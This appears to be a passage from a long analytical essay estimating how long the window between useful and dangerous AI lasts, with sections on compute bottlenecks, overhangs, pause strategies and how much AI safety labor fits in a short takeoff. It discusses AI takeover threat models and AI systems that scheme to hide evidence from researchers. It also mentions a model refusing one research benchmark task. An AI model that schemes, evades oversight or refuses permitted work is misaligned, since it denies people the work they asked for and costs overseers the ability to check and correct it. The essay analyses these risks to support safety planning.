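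The result flips if researchers need frontier experiments, meaning ones close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. Shifting spending toward raw computing power as it became cheaper suggests that it can replace staff, whereas shifting spending toward frontier experiments as they became more expensive suggests that companies couldn't do without them. When computing was measured in frontier experiments, the estimated response was −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra labor would achieve almost nothing without more of those experiments.

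Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

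Forecasters have therefore relied on judgment. Kwa's simpler model for METR sets ρ at 0, while the AI Futures Model uses a median of −0.15, which gives a ceiling of about 100 times if α is 0.5. At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume, partly for simplicity, that progress in algorithms depends only on computing power for experiments. If that were true, automating research labor would not shorten the window.

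### Do useful experiments have to be large?

Some of the most valuable improvements seem to work only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) warns that such improvements can look modest in small tests, so researchers may need a lot of computing power to recognize them. Cunningham and colleagues report the same team's estimates that efficiency in the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the improvements that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size.

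This pattern could partly reflect what companies were looking for. They expected to have far more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods suited to a fixed supply. If the supply stopped growing, they might find different improvements.

Davidson has a stronger argument against the most severe version of the bottleneck. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near that scale were possible. Progress should have slowed if it depended on the number of these experiments, but it didn't. However, a company with a fixed supply of chips would lose the easy discoveries that came with each increase in scale.

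A more direct test would be to randomly give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Testing whether ideas still work at frontier scale would be harder. Ho and Whitfill note that it would take enough computing power for a frontier training run.

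### Ways around a shortage of chips

A company with abundant AI labor could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them.

The company could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. It could get more out of models it had already trained through fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which usually take little computing power. More speculatively, AI researchers might work out new designs from first principles and move away from today's compute-heavy training. This would reverse a long trend in AI, but that trend developed while computing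 power was growing much faster than the number of researchers.

Davidson argues that only one such route has to work. But he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year and without additional hardware, software improvements would be equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. He expects a shortage of chips to have little effect early in an explosion and much more later. Still, the early differences are large enough to matter for planning around the window. In the example above, changing ρ from 0 to −0.2 extends the window from 2.0 to 5.6 months, even if discoveries don't get harder.

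### Can AI choose better experiments?

The best evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). They created eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and defending models against adversarial prompts, and recruited 24 experts, at least two of whom attempted each task. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

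A model's efficiency score compares the chip time it needs with the chip time used by the best human attempt at the same task. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

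In the substitution formula, getting twice as much from each experiment doubles the ceiling, just as doubling K does. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, raising a ceiling of 4 to 64 without any new chips.

There are good reasons not to take that extrapolation literally. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. So models have become much faster at reaching a given result, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented methods in 540 final submissions from models, though they found none in the experts' submissions either.

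Everyone used the same coding agent, so Opus 5.5 did not win by writing better code. This setup could have made the test unrealistic, since real researchers often learn from working with the code themselves. But when Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding, its efficiency was 0.80 times the expert level, close to the 0.84 it reached when the two jobs were separate. Both scores still depend on one particular coding agent's abilities.

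Eight tasks are enough to show that the advantage extends beyond one problem, but too few to measure it precisely. A model's efficiency often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

These tasks also can't show whether AI would plan large experiments equally well, because they all fit on one chip and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. The tasks don't test choosing which problems are worth solving either, which is closer to the skill models struggled with on TASTE.

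In a side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether thinking can replace chips by making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, while total costs rose by 53%. The efficiency gain could be due to chance, since the 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18. There may be room for even more thinking, because an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

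If the three-month trend continued and the untested parts of research taste improved just as fast, the AI Futures Model would give an 88% chance of a taste-only singularity, up from 51% with Kokotajlo's August settings. The median date for superintelligence would move from mid 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, but they show that a fixed supply of chips offers less protection if AI keeps getting better at using them.

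### Waiting for the next model to train

Training time could slow a takeoff even if experiments did not. Suppose the window's opening and closing thresholds are four model generations apart and each generation takes two months to train. Training alone would then keep the window open for eight months.

A company could use part of its efficiency gains to train faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, so a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If each run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the four generations take about five and a half months. However many generations follow, the total stays under eight months, or under 20 months if each run takes nine-tenths as long as the last.

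If a company uses part of an efficiency gain to train faster, it has less left to make the next model more capable. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain would make the period from automated AI research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long. At the upper end, six months would become a year and a half. Improvements that don't require a new model, such as better scaffolding, would reduce this delay.

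Both brakes weaken as companies buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's supply grew that fast, a ceiling of 4 would rise to about 13 after one year. Political opposition could slow this growth. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data center projects were canceled because of local resistance.

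### Safety research needs chips too

A shortage of chips would also slow safety work that relies on experiments. Suppose a shortage halves the pace of a company's capability and safety research. A six-month window would then last twelve months, but the company would complete the same number of safety experiments before the window closed. The extra six months would mainly help research that needs few chips and work that takes time regardless of computing power, such as human review, negotiations between rivals and stockpiling vaccines.

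Some useful safety research needs few chips. Chen's agents used only about 75 hours of chip time for 150 attempts. Alignment theory may need even less, though AI is still poor at judging conceptual work. The tests that need the most chip time are likely to be those on the most capable models, including tests for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Developers need such tests to find out whether methods that worked on small models still work near the closing threshold. If chips are the bottleneck, assigning thousands more AI researchers to safety won't produce many more of these tests unless the company also sets aside chips to run them.

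## How would overhangs shorten the window?

An overhang would shorten the window if it let AI jump part of the way from the opening threshold to the closing one. Suppose again that an index of capability doubles every three months, and that the window opens at 2 and closes at 32, so it lasts 12 months. If unused chips or methods let AI jump from 2 to 16 as soon as the window opens, only 3 months remain. The same eightfold jump doesn't shorten the window if it comes earlier, for instance from 0.25 to 2. This is why some people want developers to use up overhangs now, and why others worry that a pause would leave an overhang behind.

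| Overhang | What triggers the jump | Effect on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that could go to larger training runs | A company moves chips from experiments or customers to one big run | The next model may pass both thresholds, with no useful and safe model in between |
| Training chips that can run copies | A training run ends | Labor for safety arrives all at once, but capability research can use it too, and a large number of copies may reach the closing threshold sooner |
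| Abilities nobody has drawn out | Someone finds a better prompt, tool or method of further training | An existing model becomes useful enough to open the window, or dangerous enough to close it |
| Stocks from a pause | The pause ends or someone breaks it | AI reaches the closing threshold sooner after the restart |

### Chips for larger training runs

If final training runs still use only about a tenth of a company's research computing power, as OpenAI's reportedly did in 2024, the company could make one run about ten times larger without buying more chips. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would otherwise take about 17 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that companies could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total chip supply grew more slowly.

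Part of this overhang may already be gone. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would soon catch up with the computing power available for it. If that prediction was right, companies can no longer make a big jump just by moving more of their chips to reinforcement learning, although better algorithms could still help.

Few chips seem to be idle. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. Rental prices for the H100, a four-year-old chip, had been falling but have begun to rise sharply. A company that wanted a much larger training run would have to take chips away from its paying customers or its own researchers. The lost revenue or research would discourage a sudden jump in training compute, though a company that believed it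 was close to superintelligence might willingly accept the loss.

### Thousands of copies from one training run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once training ended, the chips used for it would be free to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs, as *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

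An example with illustrative numbers shows how large the jump could be. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, and the finished model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to read or write one *token*, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Suppose also that 100 tokens per second do the work of one researcher. Then:

- computing speed = 10²⁷ / (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second
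- output ≈ 58 million tokens per second
- workforce = 58 million / 100 ≈ 580,000 researchers

The conversion from tokens to researchers is the weakest step. If the work of one researcher takes 1,000 tokens per second, the workforce shrinks to 58,000. The example also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. They often don't, because producing text one token at a time can leave them idle while data arrives from memory. The example leaves no chips for experiments, and it treats all the copies as separate researchers even though they would share blind spots.

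The jump is also smaller if the company was already running a slightly weaker model on a similar number of chips, since the new copies would mostly replace the old ones. It is largest when the new model is the first that can do a researcher's job.

The company could assign these copies to safety or capability research. If it gave safety a tenth of them, 58,000 would start safety work as soon as training ended. If it gave safety the share Cotra fears, 100 in every 100,000, 580 would. So the same overhang could make the window much more productive or much shorter, depending on how the company assigned the copies. Safety teams would need projects ready for them, because capability teams would probably have their own ready.

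### Abilities nobody has drawn out

Models can have abilities that their users haven't learned to use. Second Thoughts gives the example of agent harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, which break a large project into tasks that a model can handle. With a harness, a model that could otherwise only answer questions or summarize documents can build software or prepare a presentation. It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from harnesses, because the models have improved at the same time.

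TASTE and TasteVal found modest gains on fixed models. Those gains came from longer thinking alone, without new tools or further training, so they don't put an upper limit on this overhang.

Discovering hidden abilities could help safety research immediately, with no new model to train. But it could also undermine a developer's earlier safety assessment. A model that passed its tests with one set of tools might cross the closing threshold months later with a better set. If the developer had already released the model for anyone to download, it could not take the model back.

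Restricting chips might make people search harder for such gains. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suspects that companies have neglected large efficiency improvements because they could always count on more computing power. One example is researchers' slow adoption of less precise arithmetic, which lets chips do more calculations. If some of the new methods also worked at large scale, a limit on chips could lead to more capable AI once the limit ended. The post's author was skeptical because companies already have strong reasons to look for such methods.

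### Does holding back create an overhang?

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that building advanced AI soon would probably lead to a slower takeoff, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Lintz made the best case they could for this view, though neither fully accepted it.

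If developers use new chips as they arrive, AI improves in small steps, and each generation can help align the next. A government ban on large training runs would let unused chips pile up, and AI capabilities may jump when the ban ends. Making progress early would therefore leave a longer window. Hadshar and Lintz add that coordination may be easier while only a handful of companies, all of them Western, are at the frontier.

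The argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it, because developers would reach powerful AI sooner in exchange for a slower takeoff. One commenter on the post guessed that a pause might gain six months now and lose three months later. Another thought that time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research. Under both guesses, the pause would gain 6 months and lose the equivalent of 30. If months during takeoff were worth less than twice as much as earlier months, the same pause would be a net gain.

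The argument works best for a short pause well before the window opens. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof uses the example of a six-month pause on large training runs. Even with no overhang, such a pause would only postpone the window. But chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so capability grows unusually fast for a while after it ends. If that fast growth overlaps with the window, the pause has made the window shorter. A slowdown can lengthen the window only if it continues while AI is passing through the window.

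One answer to Altman is that moving faster now also brings the danger nearer. If Anyone Builds It calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to align AI smarter than people. It also doubts that using every chip would keep progress gradual. Even if the first such AI needed a large share of the world's computing power, it might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand like it run at high speed. There is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much energy as a large light bulb.

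Racing has not kept the supply of chips small, either. Altman later sought far more of them, which *If Anyone Builds It* takes as a sign that the argument was an excuse. According to *Second Thoughts*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Those chips are already in use, so they aren't an overhang in the usual sense, but a sudden improvement in software could spread across all of them.

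A pause might also slow the growth of the overhang itself. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that if companies couldn't do large training runs, they would want fewer chips, invest less in research and hire fewer people. Some of the work left undone during the pause has to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up at once. People who fear overhangs often expect a slow takeoff to last only a couple of years. A pause would shorten that period substantially only if AI used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

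A commenter replied with a much more alarming estimate for a three-year pause:

- Three new generations of chips, each four times as good, would give a 64-fold gain.
- Better algorithms would give another 64-fold gain.
- Spending on the largest run would double each year, for an eightfold gain.

Multiplied together, these allow a training run that is effectively about 32,000 times larger. The post's author objected that Nvidia plans its production around expected demand, which would fall during a pause. The commenter replied that people would still want chips for video games and running existing models.

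Events have supported the commenter's view on chips, since agents now use so much computing power that manufacturers would have good reason to keep expanding even if large training runs stopped. The figure of 32,000 is still probably too high, because it assumes that all three inputs keep growing at full speed and that developers can use everything at once. A company learns from each large run how to do the next one, as *Cruxes for overhang* points out, so skipping several sizes would cause problems.

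*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for past technologies that leapt ahead to catch up after an interruption, and concluded that such leaps are uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, but the burst of progress didn't last. The US Navy between the world wars may be another example, although the other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern. These cases are weak evidence about AI because none of the technologies could help design its own successor.

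### What to halt first

A pause can cover chip production and algorithmic research as well as training. The order matters because new chips and algorithms become an overhang only if training isn't using them. Suppose the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. A government halts chip production, algorithmic research and large training runs one year apart, and until training stops, it uses every improvement as it arrives:

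| Order of halts | Growth before training stops | Unused stock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, algorithms, training | 3 times | none |
| Chips, training, algorithms | 3 times | 3 times |
| Training, chips, algorithms | none | 30 times |
| Training, algorithms, chips | none | 33 times |

Halting training before chip production gives immediate protection but leaves a large stock of chips that anyone who breaks the rules could use. Halting chip production first leaves little or no such stock, but it lets AI become more capable before training stops. That may be too risky if AI is already close to the threshold at which the window closes.

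The table probably understates the benefit of limiting chips first. If algorithms improve only through experiments, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, limiting chips also slows algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting chips would be ineffective, because many past improvements helped more at larger scale.

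AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* nevertheless recommends holding back algorithms while chips accumulate. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the agreement failed. Computing power would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Someone who broke the agreement could also use every algorithm the agreement had banned.

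How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times as fast would change little. But if a chip shortage would have prevented the explosion, the deal would have created the danger it was meant to avoid.

Plan A proposes that each country keep its data centers where the other can destroy them if it catches a violation. Forethought doubts that either country would follow through, since destroying the data centers would do certain and enormous economic damage. Even a few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly, partly because governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones.

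AI Futures Project prefers chips for safety reasons. With more computing power, developers can run large models that reason in readable text. Getting the same ability from fewer chips may require designs whose reasoning people can't read. Software is also easier than hardware for a secret project to steal. Forethought accepts both points but isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

Some overhangs would grow even during a strict pause. The simplest proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers, which rules out training. Companies could still generate and store training data for later, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

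### Small steps or one jump

Cotra would rather have AI capabilities rise gradually than pause and then jump when the pause ends. She would like takeoff to last ten years or more, but she told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't advocate stopping for ten years and then starting again. She imagines many small pauses, during which AI labor goes to protective work. Between pauses, it might be worth making AI somewhat more capable, especially at something like biodefense, if people could still control it.

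Suppose a pause has left a 32-fold stock. A regulator could raise the limit in five doublings, six months apart, with the first at once and the last two years later. Developers could then test a model at each level and use it to prepare for the next. If the regulator instead removed the limit all at once, developers might reach the top level without having worked with models at the four levels below it. Small steps also help if useful safety work at one level starts to run out, which felipecalerof considers likely in a long pause.

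The steps should probably get smaller or further apart as AI approaches the closing threshold. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and the AI is more useful for alignment and governance. A fixed limit on the share of chips that companies can use for capability research would add most of its extra time before then.

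Gradual release works only while everyone respects the limit, because until the last step a rival could still use the unreleased part of the stock. As that part grows, exceeding the limit becomes cheaper and more rewarding, which felipecalerof expects to make enforcement harder. Steadily raising the limit relieves some of this pressure, but only if the limit rises faster than new chips and algorithms add to the stock.

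## How much safety work fits into a short window?

A lot of safety work could fit into a short window, because the AI systems whose research shortens the window can also work on safety. But a company would have to assign enough of them to safety, and some work takes months no matter how many researchers there are. It therefore helps to count labor separately from time. An *AI labor-year* is the amount of AI work that would take one skilled person a year.

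### Labor depends on the share

Suppose that getting AI from the opening threshold to the closing one takes E labor-years of capability research, and that a share f of all research labor goes to safety. Capability research gets the other 1 − f, so the total research done before the window closes is E / (1 − f). Safety's part of that is

safety labor = E × f / (1 − f)

The formula doesn't include the size of the workforce or the length of the window. If E is 1 million and a fifth of the labor goes to safety, safety gets 250,000 labor-years. A workforce that does 3 million labor-years of research a year closes the window in five months. One ten times as large closes it in 15 days, but safety still gets 250,000 labor-years.

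Changing the share makes a much bigger difference. With the smaller workforce:

| Share for safety | Safety labor | Length of window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 labor-years | 4.0 months |
| 5% | 53,000 labor-years | 4.2 months |
| 20% | 250,000 labor-years | 5 months |
| 50% | 1 million labor-years | 8 months |

The lowest share, 100 workers in every 100,000, is the one Cotra fears. Raising it to 20% would give safety 250 times as much labor and delay the company's capability research by a month. Safety progress would grow by less than that because some work would be duplicated. If progress grows with the square root of labor, it would be about 16 times as great.

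A window can also be short because crossing it takes little research, and then safety does lose out. The earlier example of ten software doublings shows by how much. There, the AI workforce doubles each time software does, and r is the returns to software research. Labor is in months of work by the capability workforce at its starting size:

| r | Length of window | Capability labor | Safety labor at a 20% share |
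|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.3 months | 411 | 103 |
| 1 | 10 months | 1,023 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 15.2 months | 2,061 | 515 |

The longest window is 2.4 times as long as the shortest but provides five times as much safety labor. In all three cases, roughly half of the labor arrives during the last doubling. With r at 1.5, that doubling lasts 11 days, so a plan that seems to provide plenty of labor in total may leave people less than two weeks to use almost half of it.

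### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that AI becomes more capable only through research. This fails if there is an overhang, meaning AI can also improve by using idle chips or known methods. Suppose there are four doublings between the thresholds, and each would normally take 250,000 labor-years of research. If AI gets through the first three because of an overhang, and safety gets 20% of the labor, then safety receives about 62,500 labor-years instead of 250,000.

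New chips also make AI more capable without research. If they supply half of the progress, E falls by half, and so does the safety labor. But the new chips can also run more AI researchers. If chip deliveries, rather than research labor, determine when the window closes, the safety labor equals safety's share of the workforce multiplied by the length of the window, so a longer window does allow more safety work.

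Some safety work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, barely depends on AI labor at all.

### Eight years of work in two months

The commenter on *The Problem* who expected more than half a year of very helpful AI also estimated how much work AI could do in that time. The estimate assumes a company whose AI does about 3 million labor-years of work a year, with each system working 50 times as fast as a person. The company devotes 20% of its resources to alignment and the rest to capability.

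- alignment labor = 3 million × 20% = 600,000 labor-years a year
- AI alignment researchers = 600,000 / 50 = 12,000
- work per researcher in two months = 2 × 50 = 100 months, or about eight years
- work per researcher in six months = 6 × 50 = 300 months, or 25 years

The commenter rounds the 12,000 people down to 10,000. The total is then about 100,000 labor-years after two months and 300,000 after six. If AI then improved enough to work as though it were five times as fast, another two months would add 500,000 labor-years.

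All of this assumes that the AI systems are already almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants, that they are better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that they try hard even when nobody can check their work. The commenter thinks a company in this position would probably be fine, unless takeoff were very fast or alignment very difficult.

The other person in the exchange found this circular because it assumes aligned AI from the start. That objection is partly fair, since the calculation barely addresses how to get the first trustworthy systems, and the commenter estimated a roughly 40% chance that systems this capable would scheme by default. But if the calculation is right, it narrows the problem, because people would only have to align AI somewhat more capable than they are, and could leave it to work out how to align superintelligence.

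Before AI can do all of the safety work, the gains would be much smaller. One estimate is that AI would make safety research about 2.5 times as fast in one year and four times as fast in the next, as it goes from a moderately useful assistant to a system that could take over the work. Those two years would produce about 6.5 years of ordinary progress, which would be valuable but far less than 10,000 experts could do in 25 years.

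Nobody knows how much labor would be enough. In a separate discussion, one participant guessed that 2 million labor-years (100,000 AI systems each doing the equivalent of 20 years of work) would remove most of the risk from the next large jump in capability. The participant had earlier used 100 million labor-years (1 million systems working for 100 years each) as an example of an extreme amount of work, and thought a 50-fold difference was within the margin of error.

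At 40 times human speed, the 20 years of work would take six months. The participant guessed that AI had a 65% chance of making the jump within that time, which would leave the safety work unfinished. But the AI doing the work would improve along the way. If it worked at three times its starting speed after a third of the jump and ten times after two-thirds, the 20 years of work would fit into about 39 days. The participant roughly estimated 18 days, and gave an 80% chance that alignment would keep up if the first systems were aligned.

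These calculations show that improving AI could make up for a lot of lost time, but they don't show that it would. The second calculation gives safety only 5% of the labor but assumes a total workforce about 27 times as productive as the one in the first. Unless AI improved, the first workforce would need more than three years to do 2 million labor-years of alignment research.

### An early version from 2023

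In 2023, a researcher at Open Philanthropy made a similar calculation for a cautious group of developers with a small lead. The group keeps pace with its rivals until going further would be too dangerous. It then stops capability research and uses all of its AI for alignment research until the rivals catch up.

The calculation assumes a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips in early 2023. Those chips could then produce about 20 million tokens per second. If 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a researcher's time, and each AI researcher writes in ten parallel streams of 50 tokens per second, then:

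- tokens per AI researcher = 10 × 50 = 500 per second
- AI researchers = 20 million / 500 = 40,000
- speed = 500 / 100 = 5 times a person's
- speed if people work a third of the day = 15 times a person's

Each month of lead would therefore provide 15 months of work by 40,000 researchers. The published figure is 15,000 researchers because the calculation used the speed of 15 as the divisor, when the correct divisor given the inputs is 5. The corrected total is 50,000 labor-years per month of lead, which happens to equal the alignment labor in the later exchange.

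Unlike in the effort-share formula, time matters here. Once the group stops capability research, doing more research no longer brings the closing threshold nearer, so doubling the lead doubles the available labor. But if a rival steals the model, the lead ends immediately.

The researcher admitted that the figure of 100 tokens was more or less made up, and a token count doesn't show whether people can trust the result. The researcher distinguished AI that is safe from AI that developers have good enough reason to consider safe, and only the second kind is much use to a careful developer.

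### What 10,000 agents did in 88 hours

AI workforces of this size already exist. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians at the company directed 10,000 autonomous agents running on a model the public cannot use. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the agents worked largely on their own for 88 hours. The problem was one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

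That is 880,000 agent-hours. If an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician, and a mathematician works 2,000 hours a year, the agents did 440 labor-years of work in less than four days. If they work 50 times as fast, they did 22,000 labor-years. Neither conversion is reliable, since many of the agents probably pursued similar ideas or hit dead ends.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it was $5 million, running the same number of agents for two months would cost about $80 million. A leading AI company could afford that for safety research if it had suitable problems ready.

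Navier–Stokes was an unusually suitable problem because the question had been fixed since 2000 and a computer could check the answer. The agents could therefore make a huge number of mistakes without anyone having to find them all by hand. OpenAI's result passed a check in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

The agents also had earlier human work to build on. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the previous few years developing a possible approach. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute also matters for estimates of AI labor. If the agents began with a good strategy, the 88 hours are better evidence of how fast they can carry out a strategy than of how fast they can find one.

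### Why alignment may be different

Alignment researchers have not agreed on a theorem whose proof would show that a new AI system is safe to use. AI agents could quickly prove a statement about a simplified model of AI, but people would still have to judge whether the statement applies to the real system.

*The Problem* adds that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in weaker, safer systems. Developers would have to solve those problems on the first critical try, with little chance to learn from failure. A failed attempt to align superintelligence could end human control, whereas a failed attempt in the Navier–Stokes case only used up computing time.

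A defender of the essay put this in rough numbers in the comments on *The Problem*. Suppose two dozen things change between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Half of them give early signs that careful developers notice, and the developers imagine another six in advance. That leaves six surprises. If each had an independent 10% chance of defeating the safety methods, the methods would survive all six only 53% of the time.

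More labor would help if it turned surprises into problems developers had prepared for. With only two surprises left, the chance of success would be 81%. Much depends on which differences between weak and strong AI matter. Crash tests are good evidence about cars because the cars people drive are nearly identical to the ones tested. Tests of satellite parts are weaker evidence because engineers can put the parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity.

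The best use of a short window might be to turn more alignment work into mathematical problems like Navier–Stokes. Cotra suggested to 80,000 Hours that if AI becomes very good at mathematics, funders should consider moving their technical grants toward more mathematical safety research. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* would spend the years before the window on problems that are hard to automate now but that people could make easier to automate.

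### What more AI labor cannot speed up

AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do about eight years of thinking in two months, but it would complete far less than eight years of research if experiments and human review took as long as before. Suppose one round of alignment research takes a person 30 days of thinking, followed by 5 days of experiments and 3 days of human review. The AI would cut the thinking to 0.6 days, but the round would still take 8.6 days. It would finish seven rounds in two months, compared with nearly 80 in eight years of ordinary research.

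A company could run thousands of such projects at once. This helps when the projects are alternatives, such as different methods for fixing the same failure, but not when each round depends on the results of the last, because adding projects doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

A shortage of chips would limit experiments too. The commenter who made the 3-million estimate acknowledged this, but pointed out that AI could still spend a very long time on purely conceptual work. People find that work the hardest to check, so they may have the most trouble using the kind of labor that is easiest to add.

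Human review could become the tightest limit. Suppose 1,000 experts each check ten person-days of work per day. In six months they would get through 5,000 labor-years, less than 2% of the 300,000 that AI had produced. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if people check everything, they slow the work down, and if they don't, they may hand AI the power to take over. Developers need ways to rely on AI's work without checking all of it.

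*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two views of how future AI labor affects the value of human research today. In the additive model, human and AI research count toward the same total, so if AI will soon do thousands of times as much, human work done now hardly matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so better human understanding makes all of the AI labor more useful. If earlier study doubles what people get from 300,000 labor-years of AI work, that study was worth as much as another 300,000 labor-years.

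One commenter doubted that expertise in a particular problem would be the bottleneck for long, and thought people should work on ways to supervise AI, such as monitoring its reasoning and using formal proofs. These would let developers safely use stronger models on every problem. Another commenter objected that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to know when a stronger model is as safe as a weaker one. Developing expertise and improving supervision need not compete much, because someone has to know what good alignment research looks like in order to build a system that checks it.

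AI may also be better at proposing projects than at carrying them out. Cotra expects it to learn fastest on tasks where success is visible soon. An expert can read and approve a plan for protective equipment in an afternoon, but running a year-long project with thousands of people and robots gives much slower feedback. Wiblin, who interviewed her, imagined an AI that could design a device to protect people from a new disease and tell them to make ten billion of it, but couldn't help them manufacture it.

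### Does safety need as much work as capability?

If safety needs S labor-years to keep up while capability research uses E, the smallest sufficient share is

f = S / (S + E)

A 5% share is enough only if safety needs no more than about a nineteenth as much work as capability. If safety needs a quarter as much, the share has to be 20%, and if it needs just as much, 50%.

The critic in the exchange under *The Problem* saw no reason to think safety needs less work than getting from human-level AI to superintelligence, and expected AI to be more useful for capability research than for safety. If safety needed as much work as capability research and AI were half as productive at it, safety would need two-thirds of the total AI labor.

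This critic denied that Carlsmith's safety loop is comparable to the capability loop, because each advance in AI seems to put safety further behind. On this view, safety research could catch up only if AI progress were halted or hit a natural barrier. The gap would still grow in a slow takeoff, but less quickly.

One reply is that some of the disadvantage is temporary. Capability researchers can test their ideas on today's models, while alignment researchers often have to prepare for models that don't exist yet. Once AI can do a researcher's job, alignment researchers will be able to study something much closer to the real problem. They can also learn a good deal without a scheming system, for instance by telling a model to act maliciously and testing whether their safeguards stop it.

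Scheming is an exception because a system that schemes tries to avoid producing the evidence researchers want. Capability researchers rarely face a similar problem. Calling the disadvantage permanent therefore seems too strong for safety research as a whole, but a lasting disadvantage is plausible for work on protecting against deception.

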